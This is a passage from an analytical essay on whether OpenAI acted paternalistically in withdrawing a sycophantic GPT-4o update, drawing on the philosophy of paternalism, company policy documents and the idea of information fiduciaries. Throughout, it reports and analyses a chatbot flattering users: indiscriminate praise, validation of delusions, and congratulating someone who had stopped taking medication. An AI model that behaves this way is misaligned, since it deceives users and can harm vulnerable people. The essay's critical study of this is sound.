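So on Dworkin's definition the charge of paternalism may fail at the first condition. That would not fully answer the charge, because some acts that restrict nobody are still patronising. The philosopher Seana Shiffrin, whose account Begon also reviews, gives the example of refusing to help someone build shelves because it would be good for them to learn carpentry. The refusal leaves the person as free as before, but they have good reason to be annoyed by it.

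### Users who had asked for the change

The users who complained about HH had in effect consented to its withdrawal, but they couldn't consent for the users who were happy with it, just as one patient can't consent to another's operation.

The complaints gave OpenAI a reason to withdraw HH that had nothing to do with protecting the people who liked it. If a café owner turns the music down because half the customers asked, the other half may think the owner took the wrong side, but they have no reason to feel patronised, because the owner wasn't trying to protect their hearing. To the extent that OpenAI was responding to complaints, HH's fans were in the same position.

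The label "paternalism" fits less well if OpenAI was protecting some users from HH and its fans lost it as a side effect. Dworkin calls paternalism "impure" when it restricts more people than it is meant to protect. Someone who used HH for brainstorming lost it partly because of what it might write to a person who had stopped taking medication. That is a real loss for the first user, but it doesn't imply that their judgment was poor.

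OpenAI might also have counted on users agreeing once they heard its reasons. Begon describes a case from the philosopher Daniel Groll, in which a doctor fears that an unconscious patient will refuse surgery and so operates before the patient wakes. The doctor acts paternalistically even if the patient would have agreed, because the doctor chose not to wait in order to avoid a refusal. A company that withdraws a model before asking users because the model does damage every day it stays available is in a different position from one that doesn't ask because it fears the answer.

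### Ending a deception

OpenAI can also say that it stopped misleading people, since it called HH's replies disingenuous itself. Dworkin treats lying as a clear case of interference, and he discusses lies told for someone else's good, such as a doctor's false assurance that a patient has no fatal disease. The lie is what makes the doctor paternalistic, so a doctor who stops lying ends the paternalism, even if the patient was happier before. Kantians object to paternalism and lying for the same reason, that both fail to respect people as rational agents, so they could hardly demand that OpenAI keep HH running.

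Dworkin defines a lie as an assertion that the speaker doesn't believe. HH may not have lied in this sense, because it is unclear whether a language model believes anything. But people can be misled without a lie. A patient who takes a placebo may well feel better, but still reasons about the treatment from a false premise. Users who mistook HH's praise for an assessment also reasoned from a false premise, and after the weekend of 26 April OpenAI could no longer claim that it didn't know.

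ChatGPT's praise convinced one Reddit user in the study by Noshin and colleagues that a project would succeed. After realizing that the praise was just people-pleasing, the user lost all motivation, quit the project and wrote that they could no longer tell what was real. Respect for people's choices would be an odd reason to leave them in that position.

This defence doesn't cover people who know that the praise is empty and don't mind it, or like it anyway. One user in the same study advised others to skip the compliments. Another, who worked in mental health, valued that GPT-4o told distressed people how far they had come. Noshin and colleagues estimate that about 10% of the discussions expressed positive feelings about sycophancy or related behaviour and about 9.5% expressed serious concerns. These are keyword counts, too crude to show which group is larger, but neither is negligible.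 Someone who sees through flattery isn't deceived by it, so a developer needs another reason to take it away.

### Mixed motives

Dworkin's third condition contains the word "only", and he wonders whether that is too strong. It is, because a paternalistic decision is no less paternalistic when it also helps a company's reputation. OpenAI had several reasons to withdraw HH. The model broke the company's published rule against flattery, embarrassed the company, annoyed many users and put some people at risk. Read literally, "only" would clear OpenAI of paternalism because it was also worried about its reputation.

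A better test is whether the other reasons would have been enough on their own. If the bad press alone would have led OpenAI to withdraw HH, users can call the company self-interested but not paternalistic. If OpenAI acted only because it also thought flattery was bad for users, they can still call it paternalistic. Outsiders can't tell which is true, but the people who made the decision probably can. They should be honest with themselves about it, because a company that mistakes embarrassment for concern will stop protecting users once people stop posting embarrassing screenshots.

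Preventing harm to other people is a separate matter from paternalism. Dworkin compares a ban on making cigarettes with a ban on polluting the air. The cigarette ban is paternalistic, even though it restricts manufacturers, because informed smokers accept the risk to themselves. The pollution ban isn't, because the people who breathe the air never accepted the risk. When a chatbot assures someone that they were right to walk out on their partner, the user is like the smoker and the partner is like the people who breathe the polluted air. Cheng and colleagues found that sycophantic advice makes people less willing to make amends, so a developer can defend less flattering advice about quarrels as a way to protect the other person, without claiming to know what is good for the user. OpenAI hardly used this argument, and the safety concerns in its longer post were mostly about the users themselves.

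Shiffrin's view makes it harder to clear the developer of paternalism. She imagines a park ranger who stops someone from making a difficult climb because the climber's spouse would be grief-stricken if it went wrong. She thinks this is paternalistic, whoever benefits, because the ranger takes over a decision that belongs to the climber. Begon reports that few people share her intuition, but it still suggests a limit. A developer that trained a chatbot to steer users towards reconciliation, for their partners' sake, would be meddling in their relationships, while training it not to assure users that they are in the right would interfere much less.

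### What an override implies about users

Under Quong's definition, whether an override is paternalistic depends largely on what users know. He holds that acting on the fact that someone blamelessly lacks information implies no negative judgment of them. No user could see from a single conversation that HH praised good and bad business plans alike. If OpenAI withdrew HH for that reason, it wasn't being paternalistic in Quong's sense. It was being paternalistic if it thought people would fall for the praise even after learning how freely HH gave it, because it was then judging their reasoning or willpower.

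The same distinction applies to a developer's reasons for discounting ratings. The developer can object to the evidence, saying that users rate a reply before they know whether the advice worked, or to the users' judgment, saying that people reward whoever agrees with them. OpenAI's statement that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses" is closer to the second.

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) gives developers a reason to be careful with that second remark. It tracks sycophancy through the training stages of several open models and concludes that most of it arises in pre-training and in the stage where a model imitates example responses. Preference training comes later and plays a secondary role. Explaining sycophancy by users' tastes therefore tends to hide developers' decisions. HH may be an exception, since OpenAI had just added a reward based on thumbs ratings.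 But GG also flattered people, and OpenAI would need better evidence before attributing that to its users' weakness for compliments.

Even if a developer does take a low view of its users' judgment, it might not wrong them. Quong argues that paternalism is presumptively wrong because it treats adults as unable to pursue their own good, and so denies their status as free and equal citizens. Turner (2024), in *Paternalism at a Distance*, replies that nobody's moral status depends on making good decisions. Everyone makes mistakes about what is best for them, and a well-founded belief that someone is making one doesn't lower their moral status. Turner worries more about social status, because other people may look down on those a policy singles out as needing protection.

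Quong objects that general policies ignore differences between individuals, and so restrict sensible people along with reckless ones. Turner thinks this makes them more respectful, because they stigmatise nobody. A less flattering default also applies to everyone, so it would be far less insulting to a user than a chatbot that praised most people but had classified that user as too fragile for compliments. Turner is defending governments, however, and adds that they have to reassure people that they don't consider themselves better than those they govern. A company would have to reassure its users at least as much.

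### When paternalism is justified

If an override is paternalistic after all, John Stuart Mill would have opposed it. Dworkin opened an earlier essay, also called *Paternalism*, with the principle from Mill's *On Liberty* that people may interfere with someone's freedom only to protect others. An adult's own good is not a sufficient reason. Mill held this partly because outsiders tend to guess wrong, but he also thought that a person's way of living is best "because it is his own mode".

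Mill made an exception for ignorance. In his example, a bystander may hold back a man who is about to cross an unsafe bridge if there is no time to warn him. If the man already knows the bridge is unsafe and wants to cross anyway, the bystander has to let him go.

The legal philosopher Joel Feinberg developed this into a general position called soft paternalism. It holds that others may protect people from harmful choices that aren't voluntary, but must leave voluntary choices alone, however harmful. Hard paternalists think it can be right to override even a voluntary, informed choice. According to Begon, Feinberg thinks coercion, ignorance of the facts, a disturbed emotional state, bad reasoning or a lack of careful thought can make a choice less than voluntary. Arneson (2005), in *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism*, quotes Feinberg's reason for leaving voluntary choices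 alone, which is that a life that someone endangers "belongs to him and to no one else".

Soft paternalism fits the withdrawal of HH quite well, because users didn't know how indiscriminate the praise was and some may have been in a disturbed state. It fits the aftermath less well. Once you have warned someone about the bridge, you have to step aside. OpenAI had publicly explained HH's flattery by 2 May, so a consistent soft paternalist would then have let informed adults return to HH. OpenAI didn't offer that. Feinberg's argument therefore supports a pause in which the company warns people, but permanent removal needs a further reason, such as harm to others or that a company may stop running a model it considers bad work.

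Critics object that voluntariness comes in degrees, so much depends on an arbitrary threshold. This problem is worse for ratings, because a thumbs-up takes a second and hardly anyone thinks it over. By Feinberg's criteria, almost none of them is fully voluntary, and a developer could use that to dismiss any rating it disliked. Feinberg would answer that he allows interference only where the choice is harmful, and a little excessive praise for someone's holiday plans harms nobody. Arneson, whom Begon quotes, adds that some people have a settled taste for acting on impulse, and they may not want anyone to protect them from it.

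The user's goal also matters. Dworkin distinguishes weak paternalists, who correct only the means people choose, from strong ones, who also correct their ends. A weak paternalist could train a model not to flatter someone who asks whether a business plan will work, because flattery defeats the purpose of asking. But they would have no grounds for stopping the model from cheering up someone who asks for it after a rejection, because comfort is the end that person chose.

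### Defaults that leave options open

Sunstein and Thaler (2003), in *Libertarian Paternalism Is Not an Oxymoron*, offer a more permissive defence. They argue that people's preferences are often ill-formed, and that default rules and the framing of options influence choices whatever anyone intends, so "a form of paternalism cannot be avoided". A school cafeteria has to put some food at eye level, so it may as well be fruit. They think institutions should steer people towards what is good for them, as long as other options stay open. For example, employers can enrol staff in a pension plan and let them opt out. In a shorter paper, Thaler and Sunstein suggest asking how to choose among paternalistic options rather than whether to be paternalistic.

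They are right that some default is unavoidable. ChatGPT needs a manner for users who haven't asked for one, and letting thumbs ratings decide is as much a choice as ignoring them, so OpenAI can't be blamed just for choosing. But their defence of setting a default depends on leaving the alternatives available, and OpenAI removed HH altogether, which is more like taking cake off the menu than moving it to a lower shelf. Users who knew about custom instructions could still use them to ask for lavish praise, so they kept something close to the option.

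Dworkin doubts that steering of this kind is paternalism, since it interferes with nobody's liberty, and suggests "benevolence" as a name. The better objections to it concern honesty. People may notice an arrangement without knowing its purpose, or know its purpose without knowing how it influences them. After the launch of HH, users could notice a new tone but had to guess at the reason. When OpenAI withdrew HH, it explained the change and its purpose. The weight on thumbs ratings is harder to notice than either change, and users can learn about it only if the company publishes it. Openness seems to weaken this kind of steering very little. Dworkin cites a study of end-of-life care in which a default worked just as well when the researchers disclosed that they had chosen it because defaults usually work.

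### Considered preferences

Sunstein and Thaler want to steer people towards goals that people themselves hold, so a planner has to know what those goals are. The usual way to find out is to rely on people's considered preferences rather than their choices.

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued in 1971 that people have desires about their own desires, so someone can want a thing and also not want it. In his example, an addict craves a drug but wants not to be moved by the craving. If the addict gives in, it would be misleading to say that they simply got what they wanted. A Reddit user in the study by Noshin and colleagues describes something similar, having come to accept a chatbot's flattery out of loneliness and seeing value in it, but also trying to stop. By the researchers' rough count, about 8% of the discussions were about prompts or instructions to make ChatGPT less sycophantic.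 Many of those people were probably just irritated, but telling a chatbot to be blunt can also be a way to guard against one's own fondness for praise.

A developer can't infer such desires from ratings. *Recommended Selves* (2026) makes this argument about recommender systems, which learn mainly from what people do. A click on celebrity gossip shows that the headline worked, but not whether the reader wants to be someone it works on. To find out, the system would have to ask. Thumbs ratings have the same limitation. An enthusiastic thumbs-up shows neither that the user approves of being flattered nor that they secretly want criticism.

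Asking people later also has problems. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) defines reflective endorsement as a score, *D(τ; θ_T)*, where *τ* is a person's history with an AI system and *θ_T* is the preferences they hold at a later time *T*. The score measures how far the person still supports that history, judged by those later preferences. It therefore depends on which *T* one picks.

Whether a user regrets a chatbot's praise can depend on when the developer asks. In an invented case, a chatbot tells a novelist that a mediocre first draft is superb. A week later, the novelist is grateful. After six months and twenty rejections, the novelist is furious. After five years, the novelist is grateful again, having published a second book that wouldn't exist without the praise. Of these three times, the developer would find regret only at six months. Averaging over a longer period would reduce the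 problem, but someone would still have to choose the period. And if months of using the chatbot have taught someone to love praise, the chatbot is partly responsible for that person's later approval.

Sugden thinks the whole approach rests on a fiction. In work with Gerardo Infante and Guilhem Lecouteux, he argues that behavioural economists picture each person as an inner rational agent with consistent preferences, stuck inside a psychology that makes mistakes. Planners claim to serve this inner agent, but nobody has shown that it exists, so they have to make up what it wants. If a student takes cake when the cake comes first and fruit when the fruit comes first, better reasoning won't reveal which one the student truly prefers, because taking whatever looks nice isn't an error in reasoning. Someone might likewise enjoy ChatGPT's compliments late at night and find them cloying the next morning.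 A developer that treats the morning reaction as the person's true preference is making that choice itself.

Sugden's objection works well against preferences that a planner has only imagined, but it is much weaker when the user is wrong about a fact. A user who thinks ChatGPT praised their plan because the plan was good is mistaken, and recognizing this doesn't require assuming that the user has an inner rational agent. The objection also doesn't apply to wishes that users have stated themselves. So a developer can appeal to considered preferences if it has told real users the facts and asked them what they want; otherwise it is probably describing its own preferences.

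### Consent and the single default

Two papers from 2026 discuss how these arguments apply to chatbots. In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026), who include researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, argue that AI systems should help people flourish as well as avoid harming them. They acknowledge that this invites the charge of paternalism, and reply by distinguishing "consented guidance", in which users authorise a system to help them act on their higher-order goals, from "technocratic imposition", in which someone else sets those goals for them. They leave open whether individuals, communities, AI companies or democratic institutions have the standing to define flourishing, but write that any attempt by a central body to define it alone "inevitably collapses into paternalism or authoritarianism".

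By that standard, it is hard to justify a company setting one personality for hundreds of millions of people. The company has a partial defence, because Laukkonen and colleagues accept that developers can pursue safety centrally to some extent, and they count sycophancy among the failures that safety work tries to prevent. OpenAI didn't need a theory of the good life to stop a model from congratulating someone who had come off their medication, but it would need one to train a model to make people humbler or more sociable. The further a developer goes beyond removing flattery, the more it has to rely on its own idea of how people should live.

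Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position: We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being*, make the more practical proposal that every provider should offer at least one mode trained and tested for users' long-term well-being instead of their approval of the next reply. Users would switch it on themselves and could also choose between a concierge that does what they ask, a collaborator that thinks a problem through with them and a coach that challenges them. Anderson and colleagues answer the charge of paternalism by letting users pick the mode, overrule it or leave it, and by having it give a brief reason whenever it pushes back.

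This is a good answer for an opt-in mode, but most of it doesn't apply when a company changes a single default. Users didn't choose GG over HH in April 2025, and only OpenAI could have reversed the change. Only the point about transparency still applies, since OpenAI explained the withdrawal at length, but users still didn't get to make the decision.

Anderson and colleagues don't claim to have solved this. They write that their position doesn't require replacing the default, and they concede that defaults, labels and interface design can steer people even when everything is optional. But the people who most need a less flattering chatbot are probably the least likely to switch one on. Someone whose chatbot has just agreed that they've made a world-changing discovery has no reason to look for a coach, so an opt-in mode avoids paternalism towards such people mainly by not protecting them.

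A default that nobody has chosen therefore needs a different justification. One that could work, described by Dworkin, is that an interference is acceptable if everyone would agree to it given suitable knowledge and motivation. For example, people who know they discount the future might agree to compulsory seat belts. Most chatbot users are well most of the time, but any of them might one day open the chatbot while sleepless, grieving or manic, and they can't know in advance. It would be reasonable for them to accept fewer compliments day to day in exchange for a chatbot that won't encourage a delusion if they become unwell.

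This argument is also a guess about what people would agree to, and Sugden's suspicion applies to it until a developer has asked them. It justifies only a limited change, because people who want that protection have a reason to give up unearned praise but not a friendly tone.

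## Testing a developer's claim to act on users' behalf

A company that sets a default by guessing what people would agree to is asking them to trust its judgment. OpenAI asked for that trust in its post of 2 May 2025, when it wrote that it was "ultimately our responsibility" to interpret users' feedback correctly. It was claiming to act as a steward for its users, which any company can easily claim.

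To be a steward, a developer that overrides its users' ratings has to declare what it is trying to do for them, put their interests first where they conflict with its own, be competent to judge those interests, and answer to somebody outside the company. A client whose financial adviser moves their savings out of a fund they like has the same concerns. The client will want to know what the adviser is trying to achieve and whether the adviser earns more from the new fund, and will want some sign that the adviser understands funds and someone to complain to.

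A developer needs all four. A loyal adviser who knows nothing about funds can still lose the client's money. An adviser who answers to nobody may be excellent, but the client has to take the adviser's word for it.

### What companies say they are for

OpenAI sets out its purposes mainly in the Model Spec. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) tells its models to keep the facts in an answer the same however the user phrases the question, and not to tell white lies. In one example, a user who cheated on a girlfriend asks whether she will ever forgive them. A model breaks the rule against white lies if it replies that she surely will.

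Each rule in the Spec has a level of authority. The rule against sycophancy has "user" authority, so users can switch it off, but only by explicitly asking. In October 2025, OpenAI added a rule against language that could isolate people or make them emotionally reliant on the chatbot. That rule has the highest level of authority, so no user can switch it off.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that defaults such as truthfulness "shouldn't quietly drift based on vibes", and that requiring an explicit instruction keeps any change visible. OpenAI doesn't apply this reasoning to ratings, but it should, because a thumbs-up isn't an explicit instruction. If one user's obvious enjoyment of flattery can't suspend such a default in that user's own conversation, a million thumbs-up can't suspend it for everybody else. In HH, the version of GPT-4o that OpenAI launched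 and withdrew in April 2025, a default had drifted in this way. OpenAI published the explanation eleven months later, so it is better evidence of the company's intentions now than of its intentions then.

OpenAI has kept revising the document. A revision of 18 August 2026, listed in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises, which are the source of much sycophancy.

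The Spec also forbids models from pursuing revenue for OpenAI. If someone who is short of money asks about upgrading from the free plan, the model should tell them the free plan may be enough. In its 2026 explanation, OpenAI describes this as a commitment to optimise replies for users' benefit rather than for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site".

This commitment covers what the model aims at in a conversation but not how the company chooses between models, which is a large gap. OpenAI is clear that the Spec describes the model and not the whole product. HH could be chosen without aiming to raise usage, because people came back to it more often and staff counted this in its favour when they compared it with the other candidates. To protect users from another HH, a commitment would have to apply to the staff who choose between models.

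One of the three general goals OpenAI lists in the Spec is to protect itself from legal and reputational harm. Listing this goal is candid, but it makes the declared purpose harder to use as a test, because withdrawing an update only to save the company embarrassment would also fit that purpose.

In its August 2025 statement of what it optimises ChatGPT for, OpenAI proposes the simpler standard of whether its staff would feel reassured if someone they loved turned to ChatGPT for support. HH at its worst plainly fails this standard. Mild flattery might pass, since many people would be glad to see a nervous friend get a few extra compliments.

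Anthropic sets a more exact standard in *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which allows people to rely on Claude where they would endorse that reliance on reflection. For example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn how to write it, and that is fine. The standard rightly makes the user's considered view decisive, but Anthropic has to guess at that view unless it asks. Anthropic has at least published figures that count against it. Willison quotes its finding that Claude was sycophantic in 9% of conversations in which people sought personal guidance, and in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality.

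Neither company's document guarantees how its models will behave. Askell and colleagues write that the constitution plays a crucial role in training Claude, but that training evidently hasn't rid Claude of sycophancy. OpenAI concedes in the Model Spec that its released models do not yet fully reflect the document.

### Growth targets

In an August 2025 statement, OpenAI more or less denied that loyalty to its users would ever cost it money. It told them, "Our goals are aligned with yours," because people whom ChatGPT genuinely helps will want to keep subscribing.

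This argument has some merit. A subscriber on a flat fee pays the same however long they chat, and OpenAI pays for the computing time behind every reply, so it gains nothing from idle hours as such, whereas a company funded by advertising would. But someone who renews out of habit pays as much as someone who renews because ChatGPT is useful, and in OpenAI's own A/B test, people had returned more often to a model that flattered them. A developer's loyalty to its users only matters in cases like that one, where what brings people back may differ from what is good for them.

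Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe how usage came to matter inside OpenAI. Nick Turley, who became head of ChatGPT in 2025, said that the company hired an audience measurement firm in early 2023 to track how often people used the chatbot. Some colleagues objected, asking why it would matter whether people used it. In October 2025, Turley declared a "Code Orange". He told all employees that OpenAI faced the greatest competitive pressure it had ever seen and that the new, safer version of the chatbot wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

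A developer can have a growth target without being disloyal to its users, just as a library can want more readers. OpenAI's target was for the number of people who used ChatGPT on a given day. OpenAI could have met it by making ChatGPT better at spreadsheets, without making conversations longer.

It is troubling for two other reasons. Turley named the safer model's failure to connect as part of the problem, and the obvious remedy is to make that model more like the one it had replaced. OpenAI had also studied heavy use with researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, surveying more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and following 981 people for a month. On average, the people with the worst mental and social outcomes used ChatGPT most. This is a correlation, and unhappy people may simply chat more. But a company that knew of it and was loyal to its users would pair any target for daily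 use with a check on its heaviest users. Turley may have done so, since Hill and Valentino-DeVries report only one of the memo's goals.

The rule against isolating people also seems inconsistent with some of OpenAI's earlier plans. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions* mentions a leaked strategy paper from January 2025 that presented ChatGPT as a "super assistant" competing with human interaction. OpenAI added the rule nine months later, so it may have changed its mind.

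On 1 December 2025, Altman sent staff a memo declaring a "code red". Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025), citing people familiar with the matter, reports that he called for a "surge" to improve ChatGPT. According to Fortune (2025), he told employees it was "a critical time for ChatGPT" and that OpenAI would delay other projects, including advertising. Several outlets reported on the memo, so there is little doubt that it exists.

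The evidence that Altman wanted to rely on user signals again is weaker. A Wall Street Journal article, *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google*, reports that he referred to such signals in the memo. According to the article, they were distilled from people's choices between two replies, which ChatGPT asked for millions of times a day. Staff called training on these signals LUPO, for "local user preference optimization". Early versions of GPT-4o that were trained heavily this way were hardly better on internal tests of science and reasoning, but people liked them. Engineers kept using the signals in later updates, although some staff had warned that overusing them could make the model unsafe.

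If that account is right, Altman was returning to the kind of evidence that OpenAI had blamed for HH. In its first statement after the withdrawal, OpenAI had promised to change how it used feedback to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction", and a user's choice between two replies measures only satisfaction at that moment. But "user signals" is a vague term that could include long-term measures, and by December OpenAI had tests for sycophancy that it had lacked in April. The memo is therefore poor evidence of how OpenAI trained its next model, though it is good evidence of the pressure on the company.

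When OpenAI delayed advertising, it gave up some revenue to keep its users. Search Engine Land's *OpenAI hits pause on ChatGPT ads as CEO declares a ‘code red’* attributes the memo to competition, chiefly from Google, and quotes Turley as saying that the team was focused on growing the assistant. A company with no loyalty to its users might have done the same, so the delay doesn't show that OpenAI acted for their sake.

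### Costly overrides and cheap ones

An override that sacrifices growth is better evidence of loyalty than one that saves a reputation. Invented figures illustrate the difference. Suppose outsiders think it equally likely that a company is loyal to its users or cares only about its image. If a model has been widely mocked, a loyal company would withdraw it 95% of the time and an image-conscious one 90% of the time. Seeing the withdrawal then raises the chance that the company is loyal from 50% to about 51%. If a version is winning its A/B test and nobody has complained about it, a loyal company might drop it 40% of the time and an image-conscious one 4%. Outsiders who learned of that decision should raise their estimate from 50% to about 91%.

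| Decision | Likely effect on usage | Likely effect on reputation | Evidence of loyalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Withdrawing HH, April 2025 | A loss, going by the A/B test; a gain, if mockery was driving people away | Large gain | Weak |
| Restoring GG, the March version, and not an earlier one | Avoided a possible loss | Little, since few people noticed | None |
| Making GPT-5 less validating, August 2025 | A loss, going by Turley's message | Mixed | Fairly strong, if OpenAI foresaw the loss |
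| Cutting teaser phrases, March 2026 | Perhaps a small loss | Small gain | Modest |

The April 2025 withdrawal is mostly weak evidence that OpenAI was acting on users' behalf, because an indifferent company would probably have withdrawn HH as well, given the screenshots. OpenAI did give up a model that had brought people back more often in testing, but without its figures nobody can say how much it lost. The choice of GG is more telling because so few people were watching. OpenAI accepted GG's milder flattery to keep the model's technical gains, but those gains were worth having for users as well as for OpenAI, so the choice doesn't prove disloyalty either.

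GPT-5 is the best candidate for a case in which OpenAI overruled users' ratings against its own interest. The model was less validating than GPT-4o, pushed back against delusions and became the default for all users. Whether it is such a case depends on whether OpenAI expected people to like it less, which isn't known. Two months after the launch, Turley treated users' cool response as an emergency.

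The last row of the table concerns GPT-5.3 Instant, the model for everyday chat in the spring of 2026. OpenAI made it use phrases such as "You'll never believe…" less often. These phrases encourage users to keep chatting to find out what comes next, so a company that only wanted longer conversations would have left them in.

Following users' preferences can be as self-serving as overriding them. In January 2026, OpenAI shortened GPT-5.2 Thinking's reasoning time at some settings and wrote that it did so because users preferred faster responses. They probably did, but shorter reasoning also uses less computing, so the change benefited OpenAI whatever users thought. The change is therefore not evidence of whether OpenAI acts on users' behalf.

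Outsiders rarely hear when a developer rejects a version that won its A/B tests, though these decisions are the most informative about whether it acts on users' behalf. If OpenAI has quietly rejected such versions, it could help its case by publishing a list of them, with the margin by which each won.

### Whether OpenAI could tell what was good for users

In April 2025, competence was the weakest part of OpenAI's claim to act on users' behalf. Its launch checks included no test for sycophancy, although its rival Anthropic had developed one in 2022. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's investigations team searched for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, but not yet for signs of self-harm or psychological distress. In March, Altman and other leaders had received a series of puzzling emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person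 ever had and was shedding light on the mysteries of the universe. Altman asked a few colleagues to look into it.

A company in that position can sincerely try to interpret its users' feedback and still fail, because it has data on how pleased they are but almost none on how they are doing.

OpenAI has since improved. After GPT-5 came out, it analysed a sample of conversations and estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania and 0.15% a heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. With 800 million weekly users, that is about 560,000 and 1.2 million people. It also consulted more than 90 physicians in over 30 countries. Psychiatrists at Stanford University and the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media compared GPT-5 with GPT-4o and found that GPT-5 was better at detecting mental health problems but could not pick up harmful patterns that built up over a long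 conversation.

Most of this expertise is clinical, so it gives OpenAI a good basis for overriding ratings when a user may be ill. It helps much less in deciding how much encouragement a healthy person should get for a mediocre novel, because psychiatrists have no special authority on that.

### The promise to block launches

In its post of 2 May 2025, OpenAI made two promises that outsiders can try to check. It promised to block launches over behaviour such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality, based on qualitative signals if necessary, "even when metrics like A/B testing look good". It also promised to announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

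The first promise is hard to check because a model that OpenAI blocks usually leaves no public trace. A month after making the promise, the company rolled back a version of o4-mini, one of its smaller reasoning models, when its automated monitoring detected an increase in content flags. It acted within a week of releasing the model, which was quick, but it had not blocked the launch.

To keep its promise in a case like the April 2025 one, OpenAI would have to hold back a version because a few experienced people felt that something was off, even though users liked it. It has not yet shown publicly that it would do this.

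The second promise is easier to check, and OpenAI has kept about half of it. It announces small changes of tone in its release notes. In June 2025, it also warned that an upgrade to ChatGPT's voice mode could cause occasional dips in audio quality. But its entries on the everyday chat models in February and March 2026 describe only improvements, such as a more measured tone and fewer caveats. The May entry describes improvements and the removal of canvas, a writing and coding feature. None of these three entries mentions a weakness in how the new version talks to people. Updates to the everyday chat models are the most like HH, and a warning about side effects would be most useful for them.

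### Who can hold a developer to its word

OpenAI calls the Model Spec a tool for transparency and accountability, and to some extent it is. The people who complained about HH could show that it broke OpenAI's own rules. *SpecEval* (2025) cites the update as an example of the significant gaps that remain between what developers promise in such documents and what their models do. OpenAI now runs and publishes its own tests, in which a second model grades replies against the Spec, and reports that its newer models comply better than older ones.

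But OpenAI both writes the rules and judges whether its models follow them. Dozens of employees have contributed to the Spec, and an internal group approves the final text. The company has also made many changes in response to public comments. When OpenAI finds that training has taught a model to break a rule, it treats this as a serious bug and changes either the behaviour or the Spec. Sometimes the rule is the mistake. Still, being able to rewrite the rule afterwards weakens OpenAI's accountability, even if the change is public, much as it would for a financial adviser who could rewrite a client's instructions after a bad year.

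Anthropic's constitution for Claude raises the same problem. An essay in Lawfare, a publication on law and security, asks who outside the company may have a role in shaping the document, and finds it unclear what it means for the average user.

Courts are outside the company, and OpenAI can't rewrite the law. By November 2025, it faced five wrongful-death suits. In the best known, the parents of Adam Raine, a Californian teenager, sued after he talked to ChatGPT about suicide and then took his own life on 11 April 2025. OpenAI released HH about two weeks after his death, so it can't answer the suit by pointing to HH's withdrawal. After the parents sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations.

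Lawsuits can force a company to hand over documents and money, and they give it a reason to care about rare, terrible outcomes that don't show up in an average rating. They are a poor remedy for ordinary sycophancy, because hardly anyone whose business plan got too much praise will sue, and those who do will struggle to prove how much the praise harmed them.

Regulators can act without waiting for a death. In December 2025, attorneys general from dozens of US states and territories wrote to OpenAI and other developers about "sycophantic and delusional outputs". They asked the companies to allow audits by independent groups, which could publish their findings without company approval, and to notify users exposed to such outputs. Notifying users would have been a real change from April 2025, when OpenAI explained itself on its website but nothing suggests that it contacted the people whom HH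 had congratulated for stopping their medication.

The later subpoenas from 42 states are binding, unlike a letter, and could reveal who knew what before HH launched. But they hold OpenAI accountable more for past decisions than for its next launch. No regulator had to approve HH, and no one represented its users when OpenAI decided to release it.

### Information fiduciaries

Jack Balkin, a professor of constitutional law at Yale, has proposed a way to turn such promises into legal duties. In *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment* (2016), he argues that many online companies resemble fiduciaries, such as doctors and lawyers, who must act in their clients' interest because their clients have to trust them. Clients know far less than these professionals, can't easily check their work and have to tell them private things. Online companies similarly invite people's trust, learn a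 great deal about them and reveal little about themselves. Balkin would therefore give these companies duties of care, confidentiality and loyalty. The duties would be lighter than a doctor's, and companies could still make money from data, but they couldn't act like con artists, who win people's trust and then use it against them.

Balkin was writing about search engines and social networks, but his idea fits chatbots better, because people ask them for personal advice they wouldn't usually seek from a search engine. After the withdrawal, OpenAI wrote that people had started to use ChatGPT for "deeply personal advice", and that it had a responsibility to adjust because so many people depended on a single system. It is less obvious that HH would have breached the duties, since Balkin is mainly concerned with companies that misuse what they know about a person, and a model can flatter everybody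 without using private information. A model that had learned which users were lonely and singled them out for flattery would be a much clearer case.

Lina Khan, who later chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, and David Pozen, a law professor at Columbia, think the proposal can't deliver what it promises. In *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019), they point out that the directors of a company incorporated in Delaware, as most large American technology firms are, already owe fiduciary duties to the company and its shareholders. If the company earns more when users spend more time on its product, loyalty to users means earning less. The directors' duties would then conflict, and Khan and Pozen expect users' interests to lose out. They also worry that the legal title of fiduciary would make the companies look trustworthy and reduce the pressure for stronger measures, such as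 limiting their size or changing how they make money.

Balkin replied in *The Fiduciary Model of Privacy* (2020) that the conflict is not a legal one. Directors have to pursue shareholders' interests within the law, so if the law required loyalty to users, no shareholder could complain that the company had obeyed it. He is right about that, just as a duty to shareholders doesn't entitle a factory to dump waste in a river. But the reply works best where the duty is clear. Nobody could write a law specifying how warm a chatbot may be, and in many decisions, such as the choice between HH and GG, a company can honestly describe either option as good for users. Khan and Pozen's worry still applies to those decisions, because a target for daily users is more precise than a duty of loyalty.

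OpenAI's corporate form reduces the problem a little. In October 2025, its business became a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public benefit and the interests of the people its conduct affects. They are therefore free to accept slower growth for users' sake. But under Delaware law, only shareholders with a large enough stake, not users, can sue to enforce that balance.

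A narrower duty might avoid the difficulty of defining warmth by regulating how a developer chooses between versions of a chatbot, rather than the chatbot's tone. It could, for instance, require a company to find out why people return before counting return visits in a version's favour, and to record any doubts among its own testers. OpenAI could still have launched HH in April 2025 under such a rule, but it would have had to justify discounting the testers' unease in a written explanation that it knew a court might read.

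## Choosing how to override, and how far

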